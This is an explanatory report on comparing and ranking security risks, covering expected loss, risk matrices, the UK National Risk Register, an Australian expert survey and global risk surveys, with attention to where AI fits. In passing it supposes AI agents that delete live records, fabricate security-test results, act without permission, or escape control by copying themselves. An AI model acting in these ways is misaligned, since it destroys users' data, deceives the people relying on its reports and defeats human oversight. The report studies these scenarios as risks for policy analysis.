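# Comparing AI-related security risks with other security risks, and methods for ranking them

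## What does it mean to compare and rank security risks?

Comparative risk assessment describes different dangers in common terms so that people can judge which ones deserve more attention. Governments apply it to pandemics, floods, terrorism, war and power cuts, and companies apply it to fraud, stolen data and supplier failure. Both have recently added artificial intelligence (AI) to the risks they compare, mainly because of general-purpose systems such as chatbots and coding assistants, which learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task. AI is harder to list than floods, which are events that statisticians can count, because it is a technology that can contribute to other risks on the list, such as cyber attacks, as well as appear as a separate risk. Its rank therefore depends a good deal on what people mean by a risk and what they are ranking.

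### Risk, hazard and threat

Specialists have never settled on one meaning of the word "risk". Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional body, once set up a committee to define it. The committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. International standards still differ, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast two of them. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Comparisons of security risks need a definition close to the second, because they are concerned with harm.

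The most useful version of that idea comes from nuclear engineering. For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, anyone who asks about a risk is asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. One answer to the three questions is a triplet (s, p, x): a scenario, its probability and the damage it does. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

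R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … }

Kaplan gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% and consequences of $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and embarrassment. The damage, x, can therefore have several parts that do not share a unit.

Critics of early nuclear risk studies objected that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the scenario to worry about is one nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding an "other" category to the list and assigning it a probability. The evidence for that probability is that no unlisted scenario has occurred in all the years of experience so far. This evidence is much weaker for a newly released AI model than for a type of machine that has operated for decades.

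Many security risks have no track record, but a probability assigned to one still has a clear meaning, even if readers dispute the figure. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for a degree of confidence. Giving an attack that has never occurred a 0.1% probability means being as confident of the attack as of drawing one particular coupon from a well-mixed basket of 1,000.

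A hazard is any source of harm, while a risk also includes the likelihood of that harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small risk to a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The distinction matters for AI because developers mostly measure what their models can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, insist that such capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen is a hazard, and the risk it poses depends on who can use it, what else they would need, and what obstacles they would face.

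A threat is a hazard that comes from someone's intent. (British officials often use "hazard" only for the unintended kind, and so list hazards and threats separately.) Intent affects how risk should be estimated, because a terrorist, unlike a storm, may well look for the weakest defence. *Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015), which compares ten hazards to the United States, from tornadoes to nuclear terrorism, points out that intelligent adversaries make the likelihood of attacks inherently hard to estimate. A defence that works may also move the attack elsewhere, in which case the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to the future.

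### How the choice of measure decides the order

Sets of triplets can't be ranked directly, so analysts usually reduce each set to one number, the expected loss. They multiply the probability of each scenario by its harm and add up the results, usually for one year.

In an invented example, risk A has a 10% chance each year of killing 50 people, and risk B has a 0.1% chance each year of killing 4,000. For simplicity, each can occur at most once a year.

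| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 0.10 × 50 = 5 | 0.001 × 4,000 = 4 |
| Deaths in the worst case | 50 | 4,000 |
| Chance of at least one event in ten years | about 65% | about 1% |
| Chance in a year of more than 100 deaths | 0 | 0.1% |

A has more expected deaths, but B has a more severe worst case. Someone who runs an ambulance service will probably see A during their career, but not B. A minister worried about events that could overwhelm every hospital in the country has no reason to rank A first.

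Kaplan and Garrick would say that neither risk is simply bigger. They prefer to draw a curve for each risk, showing the probability of at least a given level of damage. The curve for A stays at 10% up to 50 deaths, and the curve for B stays at 0.1% up to 4,000. Because the curves cross, the risks can't be ranked until somebody decides how much weight to give large disasters. Even a small extra weight can matter. If the analyst raises the number of deaths to the power of 1.05 before averaging, so that a large disaster counts for slightly more than in proportion to its deaths, A and B come out almost equal. At a power of 1.1, B ranks higher.

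A small change in the estimated probability can also reverse the order. If the true probability of B is 0.125% rather than 0.1%, the expected losses are equal, and any higher probability puts B first. Real estimates are seldom that precise. For some hazards and some kinds of harm, Lundberg and Willis found low and high estimates that differed by a factor of a hundred or even a thousand. They recorded the average number of deaths a year and the greatest number in a single event as separate attributes, among 17 in total, and left people to decide how much weight to give each. This seems the honest approach when the estimates are so uncertain, although it postpones the problem of finding a common unit for deaths, money and disrupted services.

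### Acute and chronic risks

Both A and B happen at a particular time. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) calls such risks acute, meaning that they are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuing pressures that do damage over many years, and the guide's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI.

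A chronic risk is hard to describe with a triplet. Climate change, for example, is already happening, so the uncertainty is about how fast and how far it will go, not its annual chance of happening. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* describes chronic risks as causing harms of their own and also making acute risks more likely or more serious. Its examples for AI include more sophisticated cyber attacks, more convincing fraud and help with the design of biological weapons. An analyst who lists AI as a separate risk and also raises the score for cyber attack because of AI may count the same harm twice.

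### Three ways AI enters security

Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might use a chatbot to write ten thousand scam messages, each tailored to its victim.

Accident risk is the risk that a system causes harm nobody meant, either by failing or by acting outside what its operators intended. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, might delete a company's live customer records when asked to tidy up a database.

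Systemic dependence risk arises when many organisations rely on the same AI systems or providers. If hundreds of hospitals book appointments through one company's model and that company's servers go down, they all lose their booking systems at once. Other software has already failed this way, and the UK Government added "digital resilience failure" to its 2026 register after the global IT outage of July 2024. The conditions for another such outage exist, since two companies held between 70% and 90% of the British cloud computing market in 2023.

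These categories can overlap in one event. If a hostile state knocks out the hospitals' provider, an attack triggers the damage, but its scale comes from the hospitals' dependence on that provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its third category covers more than dependence on shared providers, including effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, so figures labelled "systemic risk" in different sources may not be comparable.

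### Baseline and uplift

Touzet and colleagues define AI risk in terms of events "caused or exacerbated by AI", and the two kinds of event require different calculations. AI caused the loss of the deleted database, which would not have happened without the agent, so the whole loss is attributable to AI. Fraud, hacking and attempts to make biological weapons all existed before chatbots. AI changes the likelihood or scale of these threats, so it would be wrong to attribute either all cyber attacks or none of them to AI.

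To measure how AI changes a risk, analysts can estimate a baseline, which is the risk without AI or with today's AI, and then the uplift, which is what AI or a new model adds. The cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) start from attackers who use little or no AI and allow for three kinds of uplift: AI may help attackers succeed more often, launch more attacks, and reach larger and better-defended victims.

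An invented example shows how these factors combine. Suppose that without AI, a type of criminal makes 100 attacks a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs £1 million. The baseline expected loss is then £5 million a year. With AI, the same criminals make 150 attacks, 6% succeed, and the average loss is £1.2 million, so the expected loss is £10.8 million. No single factor rose by more than half, yet the expected loss more than doubled. The £10.8 million is the total expected loss from this cyber crime, of which AI adds £5.8 million.

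How large an AI-related security risk appears depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer that set a danger threshold at a model that gives a non-expert "material uplift" towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Those tools could include rival AI models. A company can test for uplift with a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. But this developer did not specify how much uplift is material, and a baseline that includes earlier models rises with every release. If each of six successive models makes attacks 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise the success rate by 77%.

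### What people use rankings for

Emergency planners are the main audience for national registers. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is for people who work on risk and resilience, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations, and helps them decide what to prepare for. Much of that preparation is for consequences that many risks share, such as a loss of power or a surge of patients. These planners need to know the total risk of a cyber attack, but how much AI contributes to it may matter little to them.

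Ranking risks matters more when large budgets are at stake. Lundberg and Willis wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security, which spends tens of billions of dollars a year, and they argue that matching capabilities to risks can save both money and lives. Intelligence agencies have a narrower interest because they deal mostly with threats from adversaries, whose plans they can try to intercept, rather than with natural hazards such as floods. A threat may deserve their attention because officials know little about it, even if its expected loss looks modest.

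The decision to release or restrict an AI model does not depend on how its risks rank against other risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Whether biological attack ranks above or below flooding does not matter for that decision. The developer or regulator needs to know the model's uplift, meaning how much it increases someone's ability to cause harm, and needs a risk threshold, a level beyond which someone must act however other risks rank.

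### The main families of method

Paté-Cornell (2025) separates qualitative assessment, which describes risks with adjectives such as "small", from quantitative analysis, which gives probabilities and consequences. Much of what is done in practice falls between the two. Risk matrices, the grids used in most national risk registers, place each risk in a band of likelihood and a band of impact. Threat modelling describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, against what target and with what result. In structured expert elicitation, analysts follow a set procedure to collect and combine experts' probabilities or ratings. A Delphi study does this in rounds, and experts may revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers.

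Quantitative models break a scenario into steps, give each step a probability and calculate the result. Nuclear engineers did this in the 1970s with fault trees, which work back from a failure to its causes, and event trees, which work forward from an initial fault to its outcomes. Researchers on AI risk also use Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. Monte Carlo simulation runs a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges of uncertainty. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) doubt that the nuclear approach will transfer without large changes, because it assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system may fail, and general-purpose AI works in settings whose limits nobody has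 set in advance.

Deliberative risk ranking relies more on discussion than on calculation. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began developing it in the late 1990s for environmental policy. Informed groups study a standard summary of each risk, covering attributes such as deaths, economic damage and the quality of the science, and then rank the risks themselves.

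## Where do governments place AI among national risks?

The United Kingdom's National Risk Register is one of the more detailed official comparisons of national dangers, with pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks and computer failures on a single chart. The current edition, released on 14 July 2026, is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's internal account of the most serious risks facing the country. It has 95 entries, of which 87 are standalone risks and eight are linked scenarios. AI affects several of these entries but has none of its own, partly because of how officials score risks.

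### How the UK scores a risk

For each risk, officials first describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version with highly unlikely extremes left out. In the pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. In the river-flooding scenario, a two-week flood in a large urban area cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, officials select one triplet from the whole set and score only that one. A milder pandemic therefore gets no score, even though it may be much more likely than the one in the register.

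Officials then estimate how likely the scenario is and place it in one of five bands: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and over 25%. Each cutoff is five times the previous one, so the scale is logarithmic. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which covers an earlier edition, explains that the top band starts as low as 25% because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely.

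Officials estimate the percentage differently depending on the kind of risk. For accidents and natural hazards, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For threats, they assess the attackers' intent, the attackers' capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine the three judgements into one percentage. AI could change attackers' capability a good deal without changing their intent. For example, a criminal gang that already wanted to break into a bank may now have better tools.

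Impact is harder to reduce to one number, because the register covers seven dimensions of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. Under the 2023 method, officials scored each dimension from 0 to 5 by the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and combined the scores. According to the UK Government's guide to the 2026 edition, the most severe consequences drive the overall score, which runs from minor (1) through limited, moderate and significant to catastrophic (5). In the extreme case where the worst dimension alone decided the score, a risk with a 5 for essential services and zeros elsewhere would outrank a risk with a 4 in all seven.

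Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities and local areas then challenge the draft scores. In 2023 their tasks included pointing out uncertainty and resolving inconsistencies between departments. Consistency matters when different departments score different risks, such as floods and terrorism.

Finally, officials plot each risk on a risk matrix with five likelihood bands and five impact bands. They also rate their confidence in the scores, and in the 2023 edition they showed the uncertainty as lines extending from each risk's dot. For the digital outage scenario in the 2026 edition, Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic, a range that covers nine of the 25 cells.

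The bands' labels can also mislead. The guide calls a 5–25% likelihood "high", while Infosecurity Magazine reports the same band as "highly unlikely". Both labels make sense, because a 15% chance is high compared with most risks in the register, but the event will probably not happen.

### Two years or five

The likelihood bands also cover different periods for different risks. Officials assess threats over two years, because attackers' plans and abilities can change quickly, and all other risks over five. According to the Cabinet Office's 2023 method, the percentage is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in that period, so the same percentage implies a higher average yearly likelihood for a cyber attack than for a flood.

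Suppose that an attack has a 4% chance over two years, which puts it in the 1–5% band. If the danger stays constant, the chance of at least one attack in five years is about 10% (1 − 0.96^2.5), which would move it up to the 5–25% band. The same would happen to any threat with a two-year chance between about 2% and 5%. In each of the three middle bands, the threats that would move up occupy more than half of the band's width on a logarithmic scale.

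For example, the register's matrix puts accidental loss and deliberate disruption of space services in the same cell, with a likelihood of 5–25%. But if each had a 10% chance over its own assessment period, deliberate disruption would have a 5.1% chance each year and accidental loss 2.1%.

Professional Security, a trade magazine, notes that the government used to assess non-malicious risks over two years as well. Lengthening the period to five years would by itself have moved some of them into a higher likelihood band. For example, a pandemic with a steady 2% chance each year has about a 4% chance over two years and a 9.6% chance over five, which puts it one band higher.

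Officials reasonably chose a two-year window because they expect the danger to change, whereas converting a two-year figure to five years assumes that it stays constant. A five-year estimate of what hackers will be able to do with AI would be mostly guesswork. The government could still publish an approximate annual rate beside each score, which would let readers compare the near-term danger from threats and hazards directly.

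### What the 2026 matrix shows

The table gives the positions of some risks in the 2026 matrix. The register has three scenarios of differing severity for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Period | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5–25% | 5 years | Catastrophic |
| Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water | 5–25% | 5 years | Catastrophic |
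| National power outage | Below 5% | 5 years | Catastrophic |
| CBRN attack, most severe scenario | Below 5% | 2 years | Catastrophic |
| Terrorist attack in a publicly accessible place | Over 25% | 2 years | Significant |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | 5–25% | 5 years | Significant |
| Digital resilience failure | 5–25% | 5 years | Significant |
| CBRN attack, middle scenario | 1–5% | 2 years | Significant |
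| Cyber attack | 5–25% | 2 years | Moderate |
| CBRN attack, least severe scenario | 5–25% | 2 years | Limited |

BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from a professional body for business continuity, identifies the risks in the first two rows as the most severe facing the country. They are the only ones with both a catastrophic impact and a likelihood above 5%, and neither has much to do with AI as the register describes them.

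AI is more relevant to the risks in the middle of the table. Among these, digital resilience failure is the register's closest scenario to systemic dependence risk. It has the same likelihood and impact scores as severe space weather, heavy snow and outbreaks of emerging infectious disease, and a higher likelihood score than a major flood or a heatwave of the same impact. The scenario covers digital systems in general, so the cause could be an AI provider's collapse or a faulty update to ordinary software.

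Cyber attacks score lower for impact. Infosecurity Magazine describes a new scenario, rated "moderate" for impact, in which attackers break into one or more data centres and steal or destroy customers' information. Recovery takes days or weeks, and restoring the information could take years. The rating corresponds to up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. New scenarios for attacks on a water company and on police systems have the same scores.

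The government takes AI into account in these entries. According to its guide, AI can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and let less skilled people carry them out. At every update, the officials responsible for each acute risk must also provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. But the published score combines the baseline risk with any uplift from AI, so nobody can work out from the matrix how much AI has contributed.

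The width of the likelihood bands makes this worse. If AI raised the chance of a serious cyber attack from 6% to 20%, the likelihood would more than triple but the attack would stay in the same cell, whereas a rise from 4.5% to 5.5% would move it to the next band. Someone comparing successive editions to find the effect of AI could therefore miss a large change but notice a trivial one.

### AI as a chronic risk

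The UK government deals with AI itself in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks under seven themes. It considers ordinary assessments of probability and impact less effective for chronic risks because these risks are systemic and long-lasting. Its analysts reviewed the evidence, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other. The analysis describes each risk as it is now and how it might develop, but doesn't place the risks on a matrix.

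"Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" is one of these risks, listed under technology and cyber security. The government's view of AI is spread across this entry and several others. One concerns the dominance of global technology companies and the resulting concentration of risk, which is close to systemic dependence risk. Others concern cyber threats, fraud, disinformation and engineering biology, all of which could involve misuse of AI.

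The analysis also includes an invented scenario to show readers how to use it. In the scenario, advances in AI-designed ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, make cyber attacks more frequent and more severe. Firms try to hire more security staff, but too few people have the skills, so many firms remain exposed. No single entry in the acute register describes this chain of events, because part of it is a labour market problem. However, the scenario has no probability attached, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to spend the next £10 million on AI or flooding.

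A risk can lack a score even when officials think it is serious, because the matrix covers separate emergencies and has no place for continuous damage. The government moved serious and organised crime out of the scored register in 2023, when it put the annual cost of such crime at £37 billion or more. Antimicrobial resistance, another unscored chronic risk, was then causing about 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, far more than the 200 at the top of the "moderate" impact band.

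That reasoning suits some effects of AI better than others. A gradual rise in fraud is a continuing pressure, but an AI system that escapes its operators' control could cause a sudden emergency. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister, Jarvis (2026), replied that the register already refers to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control. He gave no likelihood or impact for these scenarios.

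Jarvis also said the national register is meant to find the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparation. Given that purpose, a risk needs its own scenario only if it would change what planners do. If a runaway AI system shut down the power grid, hospitals would need the same generators as after any other power cut, which is a good argument for leaving AI out of the register.

The argument is weaker for measures that deal with the cause. Restarting a power station does not stop an AI system that is still copying itself between computers, and somebody would need the knowledge and authority to stop it. A public scenario would at least show which organisation was responsible. Accident risk currently gets the least visible treatment of the three kinds of AI risk, since misuse appears in the cyber and CBRN entries and dependence appears in the entries on digital failure.

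A related gap is that a matrix that plots each risk as a separate point cannot show how risks combine. Asked about simultaneous extreme weather, cyber attacks and supply-chain disruption, Jarvis (2026) said in *National Security* that the government encourages policy makers to identify linked and compound risks at every update. This could help with AI, which may raise the likelihood of several attacks at once.

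### An Australian attempt to score AI

Researchers in Australia, which has no comparable national risk assessment of its own, tried to supply the missing scores. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, reports a survey of 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. Good Ancestors is a charity that campaigns for stronger action on AI risks. Its researchers adapted the British method and asked about five threats from general-purpose AI:

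- Unreliable agent actions, in which an AI agent pursues the right goal incompetently, for example by inventing the results of a security test.
- Unauthorised agent actions, in which an agent competently does something its user did not permit.
- Misuse of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.
- Access to dangerous capabilities, in which a model helps more people to carry out cyber attacks or build CBRN weapons.
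- Loss of control, in which a system escapes human control, for example by copying itself or repeatedly improving itself.

In the terms used here, the third and fourth are misuse risks and the others are accident risks.

For each threat, the experts first estimated the chance that it would cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years. The researchers defined such harm as more than nine deaths, more than 18 other casualties or an economic cost of more than A$20 million. The experts then judged how severe the harm would be if it occurred.

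The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) names access to dangerous capabilities as the experts' top priority. The experts put its likelihood at 40–50% and its annual harm at 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion. They considered loss of control less likely, at 10–20%, but the median expert rated its impact as catastrophic, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or a cost above A$20 billion. According to Good Ancestors, open-weight misuse and unreliable agents tied as the most likely threats, and the median expert called both "likely or probable".

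Even within this survey, the order of the threats depends on how many deaths the top impact band, "catastrophic", represents. If dangerous capabilities have a 45% chance of causing harm and that harm would be 600 deaths in one year, the expected loss is 270 deaths. Loss of control, at 15%, has a higher expected loss if it would kill more than 1,800 people. "Catastrophic" covers everything above 1,000 deaths, so the experts' answers are consistent with either order.

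The experts agreed much more about the government's response. Between 78% and 93% of them, depending on the threat, thought current measures were inadequate. For open-weight misuse, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release from Australians for AI Safety, reports that 86% thought the measures inadequate and 8% thought them adequate. The researchers say this is because Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and in aircraft, but none responsible for general-purpose AI. Their conclusion about this gap does not depend on the experts' probability estimates being right.

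### Is loss of control comparable to a pandemic?

The Strategist claims that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, using the British assessment as the benchmark. The numbers seem to match. The 10–20% likelihood for loss of control falls within the 5–25% band for a pandemic, both periods are five years, and both impacts are catastrophic.

But the percentages measure different things. The British figure is the chance of one severe scenario, in which half the population falls ill. The Australian figure is the chance of any loss of control that passes a low threshold, including one that kills ten people. If the experts had answered the same question about infectious disease, a sensible answer would have been close to 100%, because influenza alone kills more than nine Australians in an ordinary year.

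A fair comparison needs the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, so the claim depends on what share of loss-of-control events would kill more than 1,000 people. Suppose the chance of an event causing moderate or greater harm is 15%. If half of those events would kill more than 1,000 people, the chance of a catastrophic one is 7.5%, and loss of control stays in the same band as a pandemic. If one in ten would, the chance is 1.5%, which is one band lower. If one in a hundred would, it is 0.15%, which is in the bottom band.

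The survey's severity question gives only a partial answer, because an expert who ticked "catastrophic" may have meant that most loss-of-control events would be catastrophic or may have been imagining the worst one. The comparison with a pandemic roughly holds if experts meant most events, but it may be off by one or two bands if they were imagining the worst. The result also combines the median answers to two separate questions, and the experts who thought loss of control most likely may not be the ones who thought it most severe.

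The shared label makes the consequences look more similar than they are. If half of the UK's population, about 35 million people, fell ill and only one in a thousand of them died, the pandemic would kill about 35,000 people, 35 times the number at which the Australian scale becomes catastrophic. Some people who worry about loss of control think it could kill far more people than any pandemic, and others do not expect this, but the top band includes all of these possibilities.

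The researchers' wider claim that all five AI threats exceed traditional security risks, such as terrorist attacks on public transport, has similar problems. In the Australian survey, "moderate" starts at a cost of A$20 million, while a moderate cyber attack in the British register costs hundreds of millions of pounds. The survey also estimated the likelihood of every threat over five years, whereas the UK assesses deliberate attacks over two. Assuming a constant rate, the 40–50% estimate for access to dangerous capabilities becomes about 18–24% over two years, which moves the threat from the top likelihood band to the one below.

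None of this shows that loss of control deserves less attention. The survey is evidence that a varied group of experts did not consider it remote, though an organisation with a strong interest in the subject chose them. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), British officials once generally considered a risk only if there was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it happening in the next year, or credible evidence of attackers with the intent and ability to act. Even a 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, some 2,000 times that minimum, although officials might reasonably ask for more evidence than a survey. The numbers do not fully support the comparison with a pandemic, however.

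### What a matrix can and cannot order

Some of these difficulties are common to risk matrices in general. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases fewer than one in ten. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

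Combining the British likelihood bands with the Australian survey's second-highest impact band (201–1,000 deaths) reproduces both problems. A risk with a 5% chance of killing 201 people has an expected loss of about 10 deaths, and one with a 25% chance of killing 1,000 has an expected loss of 250. Both risks belong in the same cell, although their expected losses differ by a factor of 25.

For a reversed ranking, compare two invented risks in that impact band:

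| | Risk C | Risk D |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Likelihood band | 5–25% | 1–5% |
| Deaths | 210 | 950 |
| Expected deaths | about 12 | about 43 |

C and D have the same impact score, and C has the higher likelihood score, so a reader of the matrix would rank C first. But D's expected loss is more than three times C's expected loss. The error arises because C lies just above the lower edges of its bands, while D lies just below the upper edges of its bands.

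Cox found that risk matrices do worst when more severe risks are less likely. In such cases, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. National security risks often follow this pattern. Cyber attacks are frequent but rarely disastrous, and the mildest CBRN scenarios in the British register are the most likely.

The first reply is that coarse bands suit uncertain estimates. Nobody can say whether the chance of a given attack is 4.5% or 5.5%, and printing either figure would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Logarithmic bands also let officials put very large and fairly small risks on the same page. These are good reasons to record estimates in bands, but they do not make it safe to rank the results. The matrix should not appear to distinguish C from D if the estimates are too uncertain to do so.

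A second reply to Cox's objections is that the assessment is meant for planning. The Cabinet Office explained in 2023 that it aims to cover a representative range of risks, rather than give a complete list in order of importance. An emergency planner can use the flood scenario to work out how many boats to buy without knowing whether floods outrank cyber attacks. But the 2026 guide tells readers that standard scales allow them to "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions", and it prints a list of the most significant risks based on likelihood and impact. Cox's objections apply when the government presents the matrix in that way.

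Blagden (2018), in *The Flawed Promise of National Risk Assessment*, drew nine lessons from the British assessment. The UK's Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the assessment's method and set out seven principles of good practice. Its reviewers considered a country inherently different from an engineering plant or a global company. They called for active exploration of uncertainty, transparent assumptions, and openness to challenge from people with different perspectives.

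The 2023 register moved in that direction. The Cabinet Office (2023) aligned the public edition with the internal assessment for the first time and released more information than before, including the method behind the scores. Officials also used groups of internal and outside experts to review particular kinds of impact. The longer window for non-malicious risks dates from the same period. These changes make the judgements easier to question but do not alter the arithmetic of the bands.

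Secrecy also distorts the comparison. In 2023 the Cabinet Office grouped some of the most sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. If a group combined a rare catastrophe, scoring 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, with a frequent nuisance, scoring 5 and 1, it would appear as a moderate risk scoring 3 on both. Anyone comparing AI threats with a grouped security risk may therefore be using scores that describe none of the risks in the group.

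### The American approach

In the United States, by contrast, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, discusses threats in prose, without likelihood or impact scores, in its Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026. The assessment presents AI largely as something that states compete over. According to Ragsdale's summary, *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), the agencies treat AI and quantum computing as central to strategic competition and warn that hostile cyber actors can place themselves inside American infrastructure before an attack.

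Describing threats in prose lets the agencies avoid several of the problems above. They do not have to choose between a two-year and a five-year window, or decide whether an AI accident belongs in the same cell as a pandemic. They can also describe how a rival's progress in AI might shift military power, which is hard to express as a number of deaths. But readers cannot check the order of priority or work out how much worse one threat is than another. Ragsdale expects statements like the one about AI to strengthen the case for export controls, spending on domestic industry and tighter rules on data. Because the assessment has no scores, critics of those policies have no published estimate to dispute.

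## How do leaders and security professionals rank AI against other threats?

Some organisations survey business leaders, foreign policy experts and insurers about which dangers worry them most. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, published the best-known of these surveys in its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). Respondents ranked AI 5th, 8th or 30th among 33 global risks, depending on the question. In an insurer's survey from late 2025, AI came 2nd. People with the same view of AI could produce all four results, because the rankings depend heavily on the question, the time horizon and the other risks listed.

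### One survey, three places for AI

The World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to choose the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale" in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against each other, came first with 18% of responses. Armed conflict involving states came second with 14%, and "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came eighth with 4%.

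About 52 of the 1,300 respondents (4%) chose AI. The lower-ranked risks are very close together, since 23 of the 33 risks each received 2% of the choices or less. If about 20 of the people who chose AI had chosen something else, AI would probably have dropped out of the top ten.

The other two results come from a different question. Respondents rated how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten, and the Forum ranked the risks by their average ratings. These rankings can easily differ from a tally of first choices, where a risk that a few people fear intensely does better. Suppose 100 people rate two risks from 1 to 7. Four think risk E is the most likely crisis and give it a 7, while the other 96 give it a 3. Everyone gives risk F a 5, but nobody makes it their first choice. E wins the tally by four votes to none, and F wins on the average, by 5.0 to about 3.2.

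The World Economic Forum suggests that AI ranks only 30th over two years because respondents see its harms as relatively distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Distance can't fully explain the ranking, because a distant risk should rank lower for 2026 than for the period to 2028, whereas AI ranks 8th for 2026. The two rankings come from different questions, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

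AI's rise from 30th to 5th is more informative, because the question stays the same and only the time horizon changes. According to the World Economic Forum, no other risk climbs as far. AI's average severity score also shows one of the largest increases, so respondents expect its harms to get worse. Its climb is therefore not just a result of other risks falling, such as geoeconomic confrontation, which drops from 1st to 19th. Only extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems and misinformation rank higher over ten years. This fits the British government's decision to treat AI as a chronic risk.

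### How the list is divided

The Forum lists "misinformation and disinformation" and "cyber insecurity" separately from AI, although AI contributes to both. A respondent worried about AI-written malware could therefore choose either AI or cyber insecurity, but not both. For 2026, AI received 4% of first choices, misinformation 7% and cyber insecurity 3%. Their combined 14% equals the share for armed conflict, which ranked second.

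Crediting all the votes for misinformation and cyber insecurity to AI would overcount, because propaganda and hacking also happen without it. But if half of the people who chose those risks were thinking mainly of AI, its share would be 9%, enough for third place ahead of extreme weather. Concern about AI may also be counted under other risks in the two-year ranking, where misinformation ranks 2nd and cyber insecurity 6th. Severity ratings do not split votes, because a respondent can rate AI, misinformation and cyber insecurity all highly, but they still spread one concern over several entries.

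Allianz Commercial, the corporate insurance arm of the German insurer Allianz, categorizes risks differently in its *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026). The AI category includes misinformation, legal liability and problems in putting AI to use, while cyber incidents have their own category. In October and November 2025, 3,338 respondents from 97 countries and territories named up to three risks they considered most important for an industry they knew well. Cyber incidents came first with 42%, AI second with 32% and business interruption third with 29%.

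Allianz's 32% isn't directly comparable with the Forum's 4%, because Allianz's respondents could each vote for up to three risks. The published percentages add up to 274%, so AI received about 12% of all the votes. Allianz also named only 20 risks, compared with the Forum's 33, so the votes were split among fewer risks.

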